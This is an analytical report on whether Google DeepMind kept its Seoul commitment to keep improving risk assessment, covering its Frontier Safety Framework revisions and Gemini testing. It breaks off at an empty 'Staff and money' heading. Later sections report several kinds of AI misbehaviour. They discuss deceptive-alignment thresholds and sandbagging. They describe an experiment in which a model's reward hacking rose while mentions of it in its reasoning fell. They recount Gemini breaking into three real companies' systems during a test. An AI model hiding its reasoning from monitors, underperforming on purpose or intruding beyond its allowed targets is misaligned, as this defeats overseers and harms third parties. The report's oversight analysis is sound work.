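# Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitment to keep investing in risk assessment

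## What the fifth Seoul commitment asks of Google

In commitment V of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Google promised to keep investing in its ability to find, measure and reduce severe risks from its most capable AI models. Google and 15 other companies made the eight voluntary commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted. Four more companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

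The list of signatories in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, includes "Google" but does not name Google DeepMind, the laboratory inside Google that builds the Gemini models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a press release from the same day, lists "Google / Google DeepMind". The difference matters when safety staff move between the laboratory and the rest of the company, because the commitment belongs to Google as a whole and still covers a team that moves from DeepMind to another Google department.

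No regulator enforces the commitments, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty. The signatories did accept one deadline, for each to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would measure and manage severe risks, by the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025.

### Commitment V, clause by clause

Under commitments I to IV, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training (I). It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them (II). It explains how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within those thresholds (III). It also decides in advance what to do if a model still reaches a threshold, which in the extreme case means not building or releasing the model (IV).

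Commitment V concerns the ability to do all this well, which includes building better tests. Running existing tests on a new model falls under commitment I, so a company that tested every model on time but never improved its tests would keep commitment I while breaking commitment V.

In the opening clause, the signatories promise to "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement commitments i-iv". "Continually" rules out a single round of hiring before a summit, and "advancing" rules out only maintaining their current ability. "Invest" is less precise. It most obviously means money, but it also covers researchers' time and computing power, and the signatories did not say which they meant.

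The fifth commitment lists three areas in which companies should improve. The first is identifying and assessing risks, which includes recognizing that, say, large-scale manipulation of users is a severe danger, and then measuring how close a model is to being capable of it. The second is defining thresholds, ideally so precisely that two evaluators with the same results would agree on whether a model has crossed one. The third is the effectiveness of mitigations, for instance whether a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents still works after a week of determined attack.

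The investment "should include processes to assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations", and to find further ones when risk threatens to pass the thresholds. Monitoring implies work after release, when users find weaknesses that testers missed. The commitment is weaker because each company sets its own thresholds under commitment II, with outside input. A company whose safeguards have become inadequate can therefore strengthen them or move the threshold. The preamble puts one check on moving it by requiring a company that changes its approach to publish the change and its reasons.

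Finally, the companies "will contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice, international standards and the science of AI risk. In May 2024 there was little of this to take into account. Governments at Seoul had only just agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to follow before the French summit, according to the UK government's announcement at the close of the meeting. Outsiders can easily see what a company contributes, since papers are public. It is harder for them to tell what the company takes into account, because it can cite a standard that never changed a decision.

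### What the signatories left open

The signatories set no budget and no headcount for commitment V. They named no baseline, no deadline and no judge.

The missing baseline is probably the worst of these gaps, because nobody can judge how far Google has advanced without a record of where it stood in May 2024. The nearest substitute is *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), a post that Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, published the day before the pledge. Lue mentioned early evaluations of deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning. He pointed to the first version of the company's safety framework, then three days old, and conceded that the science of such evaluations was still at an early stage. He also wrote that the company needed to "innovate on safety and governance as fast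 as we innovate on capabilities". That standard is much harder to meet than commitment V, which a company can literally keep by improving its risk assessment a little each year, even if its models improve far faster.

Researchers have struggled with this sort of wording before. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies (not the same sixteen that signed in Seoul) on promises made to the US government from 2023 on. One promise, to advance AI safety research, came with no test of success, so the researchers gave a company the point if its own public documents showed that it did any such research. A company could therefore halve its research effort and keep the point. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges specify both the goal and the evidence needed to show that it has been met. Commitment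 V, which Google signed ten months after its White House promises, does not specify that evidence.

On its weakest reading, commitment V is almost impossible to break, because a company could meet it by hiring one more evaluator every year. On a stronger reading, the investment has to produce results, such as tests that catch more problems, clearer thresholds, and safeguards with known failure rates. The stronger reading fits the words better, because the companies promised to advance their ability, not their spending. Unfortunately, there is also less public evidence about whether companies meet this stronger standard.

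### Resources and transparency are separate promises

In commitment VI, the companies promised to adhere to commitments I to V and to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for doing so. That concerns whether a company has enough people and money for the job today, whereas commitment V concerns whether its ability to do the job is improving. A large team that did not grow or improve for two years might satisfy VI but fail V. The reverse might be true of a tiny team that doubled in size and skill.

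Commitment VII calls for public transparency about the first six commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Google has therefore committed both to invest in risk assessment and to give the public some account of that investment. A company that built much better tests and told nobody would be breaking commitment VII, even if it met commitment V.

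The best-known complaint about Google and Seoul is about disclosure and outside testing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model, and published a short one three weeks later. Fortune (2025) contrasted the delay with the transparency pledge. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, based its case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on commitment I and on commitment VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in risk assessment. It did not invoke commitment V. The late model card left outsiders with less evidence to judge by,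 but it doesn't show whether Google's evaluators were getting better or worse that spring.

### Google's own account

Google's answer to the lawmakers was general and mostly addressed commitment I. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME, and pointed to safety checks on the company's models by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and other outside testers.

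Google describes what it does about severe risk most fully in its Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework), a published set of protocols for detecting and managing such risks. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability thresholds at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google runs early warning evaluations, which are tests of dangerous capabilities aimed at particular threat scenarios, to learn how close a model is to a CCL.

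Most of this answers commitments I to IV. The passage closest to commitment V is a promise to review the Framework at least once a year, checking both whether it is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. Google also undertakes to assess the risk that remains after mitigations, and allows for updating that assessment after release if incidents or monitoring reveal something new. So on paper, it has the process for monitoring mitigations that the Seoul signatories described. Google DeepMind admits in the same document that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Google has become better at assessing risk, since that depends partly on whether its experts' judgement has improved, and there is little public evidence of their judgement.

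Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its February 2026 report on responsible AI, does not mention the Seoul commitments and gives no figure for safety spending or safety staff. Some of the activity it lists is only loosely related to commitment V. For example, a red team (staff who attack a system to find its flaws) completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, but these covered areas such as child safety and content safety, which are largely separate from the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address.

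Other entries fit the commitment more closely. In March 2025 Google published a method for evaluating the offensive cyber capabilities of AI systems across every phase of an attack. It also added a CCL for harmful manipulation based partly on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, which is about as direct a use of research in setting a threshold as commitment V could call for. Three outside firms, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, assessed its Gemini 3 model. Google also signed a memorandum with the UK AI Security Institute on joint research, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. It described the safety evaluations of Gemini 3 as the most comprehensive it had given any model, though broader testing can still miss problems that earlier tests missed.

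One sentence in Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (27 April 2026) presents a planned collaboration with the Korean AI Safety Institute "on research and best practices" as following from the Seoul commitments. The collaboration fits the clause on contributing to science and best practice, but the sentence is in the future tense and gives no project, sum or date.

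### What evidence could settle the matter

Readers could test these statements against four kinds of public evidence: revisions to the Framework, research and its use on actual models, staff and money, and ratings by outsiders.

Revisions are the easiest to check because they are public and dated. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the Framework, from 17 May 2024 to 17 April 2026. The first came out four days before the pledge, so it cannot be a result of it. The later versions prove that Google kept revising the Framework, but not that it detects danger any better. If Google rewrote its threshold for help with biological weapons, for example, anyone could compare the old and new wording. But checking whether detection had improved would require running the old and new tests on the same model and seeing whether the new ones caught a real danger that the old ones missed. Added detail can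 also mislead. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the September 2025 revision as a fuller description of its risk assessment process, but the practice it describes could be new or old. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

A research paper shows that Google contributed to the science, which is part of what it promised. The paper becomes much better evidence if the safety report on a released model includes results from its test, and better still if those results led Google to strengthen a safeguard or hold back a release. Published papers give an incomplete picture because Google chooses what to publish, and an outsider cannot count the evaluations that failed or that nobody used.

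Staff and money are the most literal measures of investment, but they measure only inputs. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, published on the Russian technology site iXBT in August, that Google would move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, from DeepMind to its public policy arm from September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relayed worries that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move would not itself change the headcount, but it could change how early the specialists see a model and whether anyone has to listen to them, which staffing figures don't measure.

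Outside ratings have the advantage that Google isn't grading itself, but the raters work largely from the same public documents. They usually grade a company's standing at one moment, so they can show change only if they grade it twice on the same scale. They may also be grading something other than continued investment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Continued investment is not among them, and the risk assessment grade covers only its present state. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, did grade companies against the Seoul promises themselves in its Seoul Tracker, but it launched the tracker in February 2025, nine months after the summit, which is early to judge a promise to do something continually.

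## How the Frontier Safety Framework changed from 2024 to 2026

Google has revised the Framework three times since May 2024, at intervals that shortened from 263 days to 230 and then 207. Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September, and no later version appears to have come out by early December.

| Version | Published | Days since previous | Thresholds | Google's main changes to risk assessment |
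|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | 7 CCLs | Covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D |
| 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | 7 CCLs | Added deceptive alignment and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks; dropped autonomy |
| 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | 230 | 7 CCLs, 2 of them illustrative | Added harmful manipulation; required safety cases for more kinds of release |
| 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | 207 | 5 CCLs, 2 TCLs | Added a lower tier of thresholds, a check for capability changes and a five-step process |

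In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised to update the Framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promised only to review it that often, which can end with no change. The new wording may simply be more accurate, since in both versions Google says it "may" revise its thresholds and tests after the yearly assessment. But Google doesn't commit to publishing that assessment, so if no new version appears by April 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the review took place.

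Google released version 2.0 the week before the Paris summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), and so just ahead of the Seoul deadline. Google had no Seoul deadline to meet with the two later versions, so they are better evidence of continual work, although new laws may explain part of them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), links the new account of risk management to Google's regulatory obligations. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, whereas Google seems to be using the Framework for this too.

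### What Google added

The original four domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D (using AI to speed up or automate AI research). A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. A Semafor reporter complained in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that Google had given little technical detail on how it would run its tests.

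Google DeepMind also listed topics to address in later versions, including chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that act against humans. It added both in version 2.0, less than nine months later. It used the term "deceptive alignment" for the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control, and set two thresholds for it. A model would reach the lower threshold when it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out serious loss of control. It would reach the higher one when Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning.

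Google removed the autonomy domain in the same revision. It explained in a footnote that the new thresholds covered most of the advanced risk and that its study of possible misuse suggested no heightened deployment safeguards were necessary. Google also assigned a recommended security level to each misuse threshold, which it had not done in version 1.0. The original list also included Google's intention to forecast when its models would reach the CCLs, but no later version contains or describes such a forecast.

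In version 3.0, Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation and extended the use of safety cases, which are written arguments, open to review, that the severe risks tied to a CCL have fallen to an acceptable level. Version 2.0 required Google to review a safety case only before making a model generally available. Version 3.0 required a review before any external deployment and, for models that reached a machine learning R&D threshold, before large-scale internal use as well. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, justified the internal reviews by the danger that such models could act without direction and the likelihood that companies would build them into AI development. Requiring review before internal use is a substantial improvement, because a company can give a model access to its own code and servers long before selling it.

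Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are thresholds for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. The second belongs to a domain that combines misalignment with machine learning R&D, and its definition repeats the lower deceptive alignment threshold almost word for word.

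Google therefore moved that threshold to a lower tier but attached requirements to it. In version 3.0 the threshold was "illustrative only", with no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches it must undergo periodic assessments of the misalignment risk that remains after mitigations, and these must take high-risk internal uses into account. But Google removed the higher published threshold, at which monitoring a model's reasoning, its main proposed safeguard, is no longer enough. Google had said in both earlier versions that it was researching what to do about models at that level. Its assessors can still consider whether a model could get round its safeguards.

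### A new Gemini version under the current rules

The five steps in version 3.1 are risk identification, inherent risk assessment, mitigation, residual risk assessment and a decision on whether to accept the risk. Post-training is the training that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training run. If Google finishes a new round of post-training after releasing a Gemini model, risk identification is already largely complete, because Google has chosen biological weapons as a domain and written scenarios for how a model might help someone build one.

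In the second step, Google estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Because the new version shares its main training run with the old one, Google does not automatically repeat every test. Staff start with a material capability change assessment, comparing the new version's characteristics and benchmark scores with those of the last version that went through a full assessment. They may also run lightweight, automated forms of the dangerous-capability tests. They do a full assessment only if the model has improved meaningfully and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier grounds for accepting the risk.

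Suppose a model's biology scores have jumped. Google then runs its early warning evaluations in full, giving the model tools and extra computing power so that the results reflect what a capable user could get out of it. The model passes the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the critical capability level (CCL) to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

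Google must then analyse how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, the suggested response was to adopt additional capability assessments. Moving the threshold makes sense if Google set it too early, but it also lets the company turn off a warning on its own judgement.

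Suppose instead that the experts conclude the model has reached the CCL. In the mitigation step, Google trains it to refuse dangerous requests, monitors accounts for misuse and tightens security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model. For the residual risk assessment, red teams attack the protected model, and staff weigh the results alongside the scale of the planned release and the record of past misuse. Staff also have to write a safety case, which they would not need for a model that had reached only the TCL.

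Finally, what Google DeepMind calls "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, Google cannot release the model externally. For misuse risks, adequate deployment safeguards are required only for external release, so Google can still use the model internally and develop it further if it considers the weights secure enough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has since applied the two tiers in separate CCL and TCL assessments.

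### Fewer numbers

An auditor could follow this procedure more easily than the sketch in version 1.0. The thresholds and deadlines, however, have become harder to check.

Google originally aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms into a single measure. In version 2.0, Google intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Since version 3.0, it has tied the full assessment to a model's first external deployment and to later jumps in capability. A trigger based on measured capability is arguably better than one based on compute, which only helps to predict capability. But the new trigger depends on Google's judgment of what counts as a meaningful jump, whereas an auditor with the training records could have checked for a sixfold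 increase.

Google also removed the numerical example from its threshold for accelerating AI research. In version 1.0, the example was a model that made algorithmic progress three times as fast. In version 2.0, it was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. In the two latest versions, progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". For cyberattacks, the threshold in version 2.0 was a model that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The current threshold is "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Google doesn't say in the Framework how much harm is severe.

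Flynn and colleagues described the version 3.0 changes as sharpening the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. That description is partly fair, because Google had admitted in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far its thresholds corresponded to real-world harm, and a threshold defined by harm is at least based on the outcome that matters. Such a threshold is also harder to apply, because two evaluators who agree on a test score can easily disagree about the harm that would follow. Google may have more exact definitions internally, since its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons relies on "reference scenarios" that the Framework does not include.

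Google also dropped a numerical target for its safeguards. One of the deployment levels in version 1.0 required Google to set a maximum number of incidents in advance and to show before release, using a red team, that its safeguards met that target. Version 2.0 replaced the levels with a single safety case process for every CCL. This process covers more models but does not require a target that Google could fail to meet.

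### Halting work and looking at rivals

The framework weakened most clearly on what Google would do if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. In version 1.0, Google wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit the sentence.

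The original promise was not absolute, because Google could choose the additional protocols instead. Google still may not release a model externally until it has accepted the remaining risk. Its criteria also imply that it should not continue developing a model that has reached a CCL if it thinks the weights are inadequately protected, but nothing in the current text commits Google to stop. Google gave no reason for the deletion in either version 3.0 or Flynn and colleagues' announcement, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain changes of approach. The Future of Life Institute's panel has also complained of weakened pledges.

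Version 1.0 of the Framework contained no condition about other companies' conduct. In version 2.0, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", which would have allowed it to abandon the whole Framework if its competitors were careless. Google removed that warning in version 3.0 but kept the milder observation that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry uses them.

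But in the same revision, Google allowed itself to consider rival models when deciding whether to release a model that has reached a misuse CCL. Google reasons that if a similarly capable model is already public and has few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is often true of a single release, because someone who can already get dangerous help elsewhere gains little from a second source. If several companies reason this way, though, the least careful of them sets the standard for the rest. Google does not list rival models among the factors for deployment safeguards at the machine learning R&D thresholds.

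The security rule also became looser. Under version 2.0, Google could lower its recommended security level if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, Google can lower the level if comparable public models have weaker security, whether or not those models have demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

Google also softened its wording on monitoring mitigations after release, which bears directly on commitment V. In version 2.0 it said that it "will" update a model's safety case after release through red-teaming and revised threat models. Since version 3.0 it has said that it "may" do so in response to monitoring. But Google tightened its criteria for accepting risk in version 3.1. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for CCLs with "if, for example", which left room for other grounds, and Google deleted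 "for example" in version 3.1.

### The GovAI analysis and Google's reasons

The GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, judged version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement". (GovAI had given Google input on version 2.0, so it is not a complete outsider.) The researcher mainly cited the TCLs, which require Google to respond before a risk becomes severe, and a new standard called Security Level 2+. The standard builds on the second security level developed by the American research institute RAND, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. These protections include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

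Both gains depend on judgements that Google has not explained. The TCL and the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ mainly in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and the researcher found no explanation of how Google would distinguish them. Google recommends Security Level 2+ for its misuse CCLs, but can accept a lower level if its protection matches that of other models with similar capabilities.

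The researcher was more critical of the stealth threshold, which they considered arguably the most important TCL to get right. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The researcher could not tell which tests would decide this, which is a serious gap. Outside review also remains optional. Google may involve external experts "as needed" but does not say when, in what role or with what information, whereas Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

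Version 3.1 has a new governance section of only three sentences. Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but the researcher pointed out that it does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The section looks worse beside version 2.0 because version 3.1 names no internal councils. In version 2.0, Google named three that might approve response plans, and made one of them, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, responsible for periodically reviewing how the company implemented the Framework.

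Google bases its case on proportionality and the immaturity of the science. It holds that safeguards should match the expected impact of a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation". For example, it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that had reached the cyber CCL, but it does not recommend security strong enough to stop them, because AI could also automate cyber-defence and stronger security would slow innovation. People could reasonably weigh those costs differently, but Google states the trade-off openly. The immaturity of the science is a fair reason not to publish a precise threshold that nobody can measure, but a weaker reason not to say who makes the judgement, since Google named its councils in February 2025, when the science was even less mature.

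## Research, model testing and safety staff as evidence of investment

The early evaluations that Tom Lue mentioned on the eve of the Seoul summit came from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a paper that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2024. The paper reports test results for Gemini 1.0 models, which are close to a measured starting point for commitment V.

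### Google's tests before Seoul

Phuong and colleagues tested four kinds of ability. For persuasion and deception, a model chatted with paid participants and tried, for example, to get them to click a suspicious link or give money to charity. The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. For self-proliferation, the researchers set tasks that a model might need to perform to spread copies of itself. For self-reasoning, they checked whether a model could work out facts about its own setup and change that setup when it interfered with a task.

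Google DeepMind's paper "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" found no strong dangerous capabilities in the models tested but flagged early warning signs. A failed test doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding, so in the self-proliferation tests the researchers also measured how much information a human expert had to supply before the model succeeded. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when later models would do well on the tests.

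Google continued the work on self-reasoning in its later tests of situational awareness, but self-proliferation no longer has a threshold of its own.

### Research since the summit

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025), Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked where AI would make attacks easier or cheaper. They started with more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They divided each attack into phases and looked for the bottlenecks, the phases that take attackers the most time, money or skill. A model that automates a bottleneck could put the whole attack within reach of many more people, but it changes little if it only automates a phase that was already easy and inexpensive. The researchers then wrote 50 new challenges covering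 different phases.

This improved on the 2024 tests, which could show that a model had solved a puzzle but not whether that would matter to an attacker. Google also used the approach on a flagship model within eight months. In Google DeepMind's November 2025 *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff and outside specialists estimated the cost of each step in several past high-impact attacks and how far foreseeable AI could reduce it. The report cites Rodriguez and colleagues for this work.

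The threshold no longer matches the method very well. Google now defines the threshold by expected harm rather than cost, so someone has to judge how much harm a given fall in cost would cause.

The research on manipulation started before Seoul. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (April 2024), Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, from manipulation, which exploits their weaknesses. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

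The largest published experiment, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), came half a year after the threshold. Canfer Akbulut and colleagues studied about 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI model. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when the researchers told it to manipulate them, but its success varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Evaluators can count manipulative sentences in transcripts much more cheaply than they can recruit thousands of people, but this result suggests that the counts can mislead them. Because no real election or savings were at stake, the experiment can't establish how much harm the same model would do in the real world.

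*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, sets out a strategy in about 145 pages and reports no new test of a Gemini model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Against misuse, the researchers propose identifying dangerous capabilities early and restricting access to them. Against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, they propose first trying to train the model to behave well, then using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training fails.

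Much of this depends on the researchers' stated assumption that capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. Alert thresholds depend on it because a model that went suddenly from harmless to dangerous would give no warning. But the researchers also accept that AI could speed up AI research. Progress could then be gradual relative to effort but still very fast in calendar time, leaving Google less time to respond to an alert.

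Google has also built tests of stealth, which measure whether a model could evade oversight, and of situational awareness, which measure how well it understands its own circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted five stealth tests and seven situational awareness tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What reached the tests of Gemini 4 Argon

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on the model. Anca Dragan co-wrote the March 2024 paper and Raluca Ada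 Popa co-wrote the cyberattack framework, so at least some of the researchers also helped present the results for a released model.

The report covers three areas of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It treats loss of control separately, including the risk that AI will automate AI research. Its most serious finding is that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical capability levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

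This is weaker than a finding that Argon had reached them. It is a cautious way to treat an uncertain result, but it also suggests that Google's tests are becoming less informative. Evaluators can be fairly confident that a model is not yet dangerous if it fails a hard test, but if it passes, they still have to work out whether it would help a real attacker, who faces obstacles that the test leaves out.

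Google had warning of the cyber result at least seven months before it released Argon to anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card dates from February 2026, had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' published documents. This is fairly good evidence that an early warning evaluation worked as Google intended.

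Google also tested its safeguards against cyber misuse and against chemical and biological harm. It examined how much of each risk area the safeguards covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Commitment V calls for companies to improve at this kind of assessment. The longest threshold assessment, at about eleven pages, covers manipulation, which had no critical capability level (CCL) when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but now has one.

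Google's tests for misalignment have also become broader. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that Google's work on deceptive alignment tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could deceive its overseers, but not whether it tended to. The Argon report includes an alignment assessment that covers specification gaming (meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach. These are tendencies that often appear without anyone asking for them, and a test of capability alone would miss them.

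Google also checked for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its testing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that recognizes a test could deliberately score low and appear safer than it is. The report has a separate section on this problem only for these weapons. The problem seems just as relevant to cyberattacks, where a model could underperform and stay below a threshold it was able to cross.

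The report has a section on outside testing for each of the three misuse areas, whereas in April 2025 Fortune could not get a direct answer from Google on whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to British or American government evaluators. The report also discusses outside testing in general, but its assessments of AI research and of the loss of control thresholds have no section on it. On AI research, Google concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration", while finding that AI was automating some parts of the work and that humans remained involved. Outsiders would find that conclusion especially hard to check because the relevant evidence is inside Google's laboratories.

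Perhaps the most useful research in the report concerns a safeguard that might fail, Google's monitoring of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google wanted to know what happens when training directly rewards or penalizes that reasoning. Its researchers studied a small training run that was not part of any released model and looked for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

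Cheng (2026) quoted the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% from the starting level, while language about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

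A monitor reading the first model's reasoning would have seen fewer signs of cheating while the cheating increased. One small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in Argon. But Google measured a weakness in one of its main safeguards and published the numbers, which is much closer to what commitment V calls for than another statement of principle.

Cheng also pointed out a gap in the earlier testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not yet exist. A model with this ability might be able to hide incriminating thoughts from a monitor.

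### Gemini's break-ins during a test

On 18 September 2026, a few weeks before the Argon report came out, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into the systems of three real companies in May. This happened during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first.

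Irregular asked Gemini to retrieve information from software belonging to an invented company. The company's name matched a real internet domain, which Irregular put down to human error, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The test environment also gave Gemini internet access by accident. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it found login details in public repositories and used them.

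Google said that Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, that it did no damage, and that its behaviour was not misalignment. That reading is plausible, since the model had been instructed to break into something and mistook these systems for its targets. Stopping was the right response, although it had already broken in by then.

The incident is better evidence about the people running the test than about the model. Neither mistake involved a hard scientific problem. Somebody could have looked up the invented company's domain and confirmed that the network was closed. Shah and colleagues had proposed this kind of access control thirteen months earlier as a second line of defence. Google can build sophisticated measures of cyber capability and still have them run in an environment that nobody has checked properly. The mix-up may even have distorted the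 results, because attacks on the wrong system don't measure how well a model can attack the intended one.

It is harder to say who was responsible. Sabin reported that the same faults at Irregular had led to similar incidents with other laboratories' models, so Google was not uniquely careless. But a source told her that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so the laboratories were partly at fault. The case for counting outside testers as evidence of better assessment is also weaker, because several companies relied on Irregular and its mistakes affected them all.

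Irregular said it notified the relevant laboratories in late July, at least eight weeks after the break-ins. Google has not said when it learned of them. If it first learned from Irregular's notice, its own monitoring had missed its model attacking real companies. Google publicly confirmed the incidents about seven weeks after that notice, later than most of its rivals had disclosed theirs.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards. These changes count as an improvement in Google's risk assessment, though a reactive one. Adkins also said of safe development that "we invest deeply in this area", but gave no figure.

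### Staff and money

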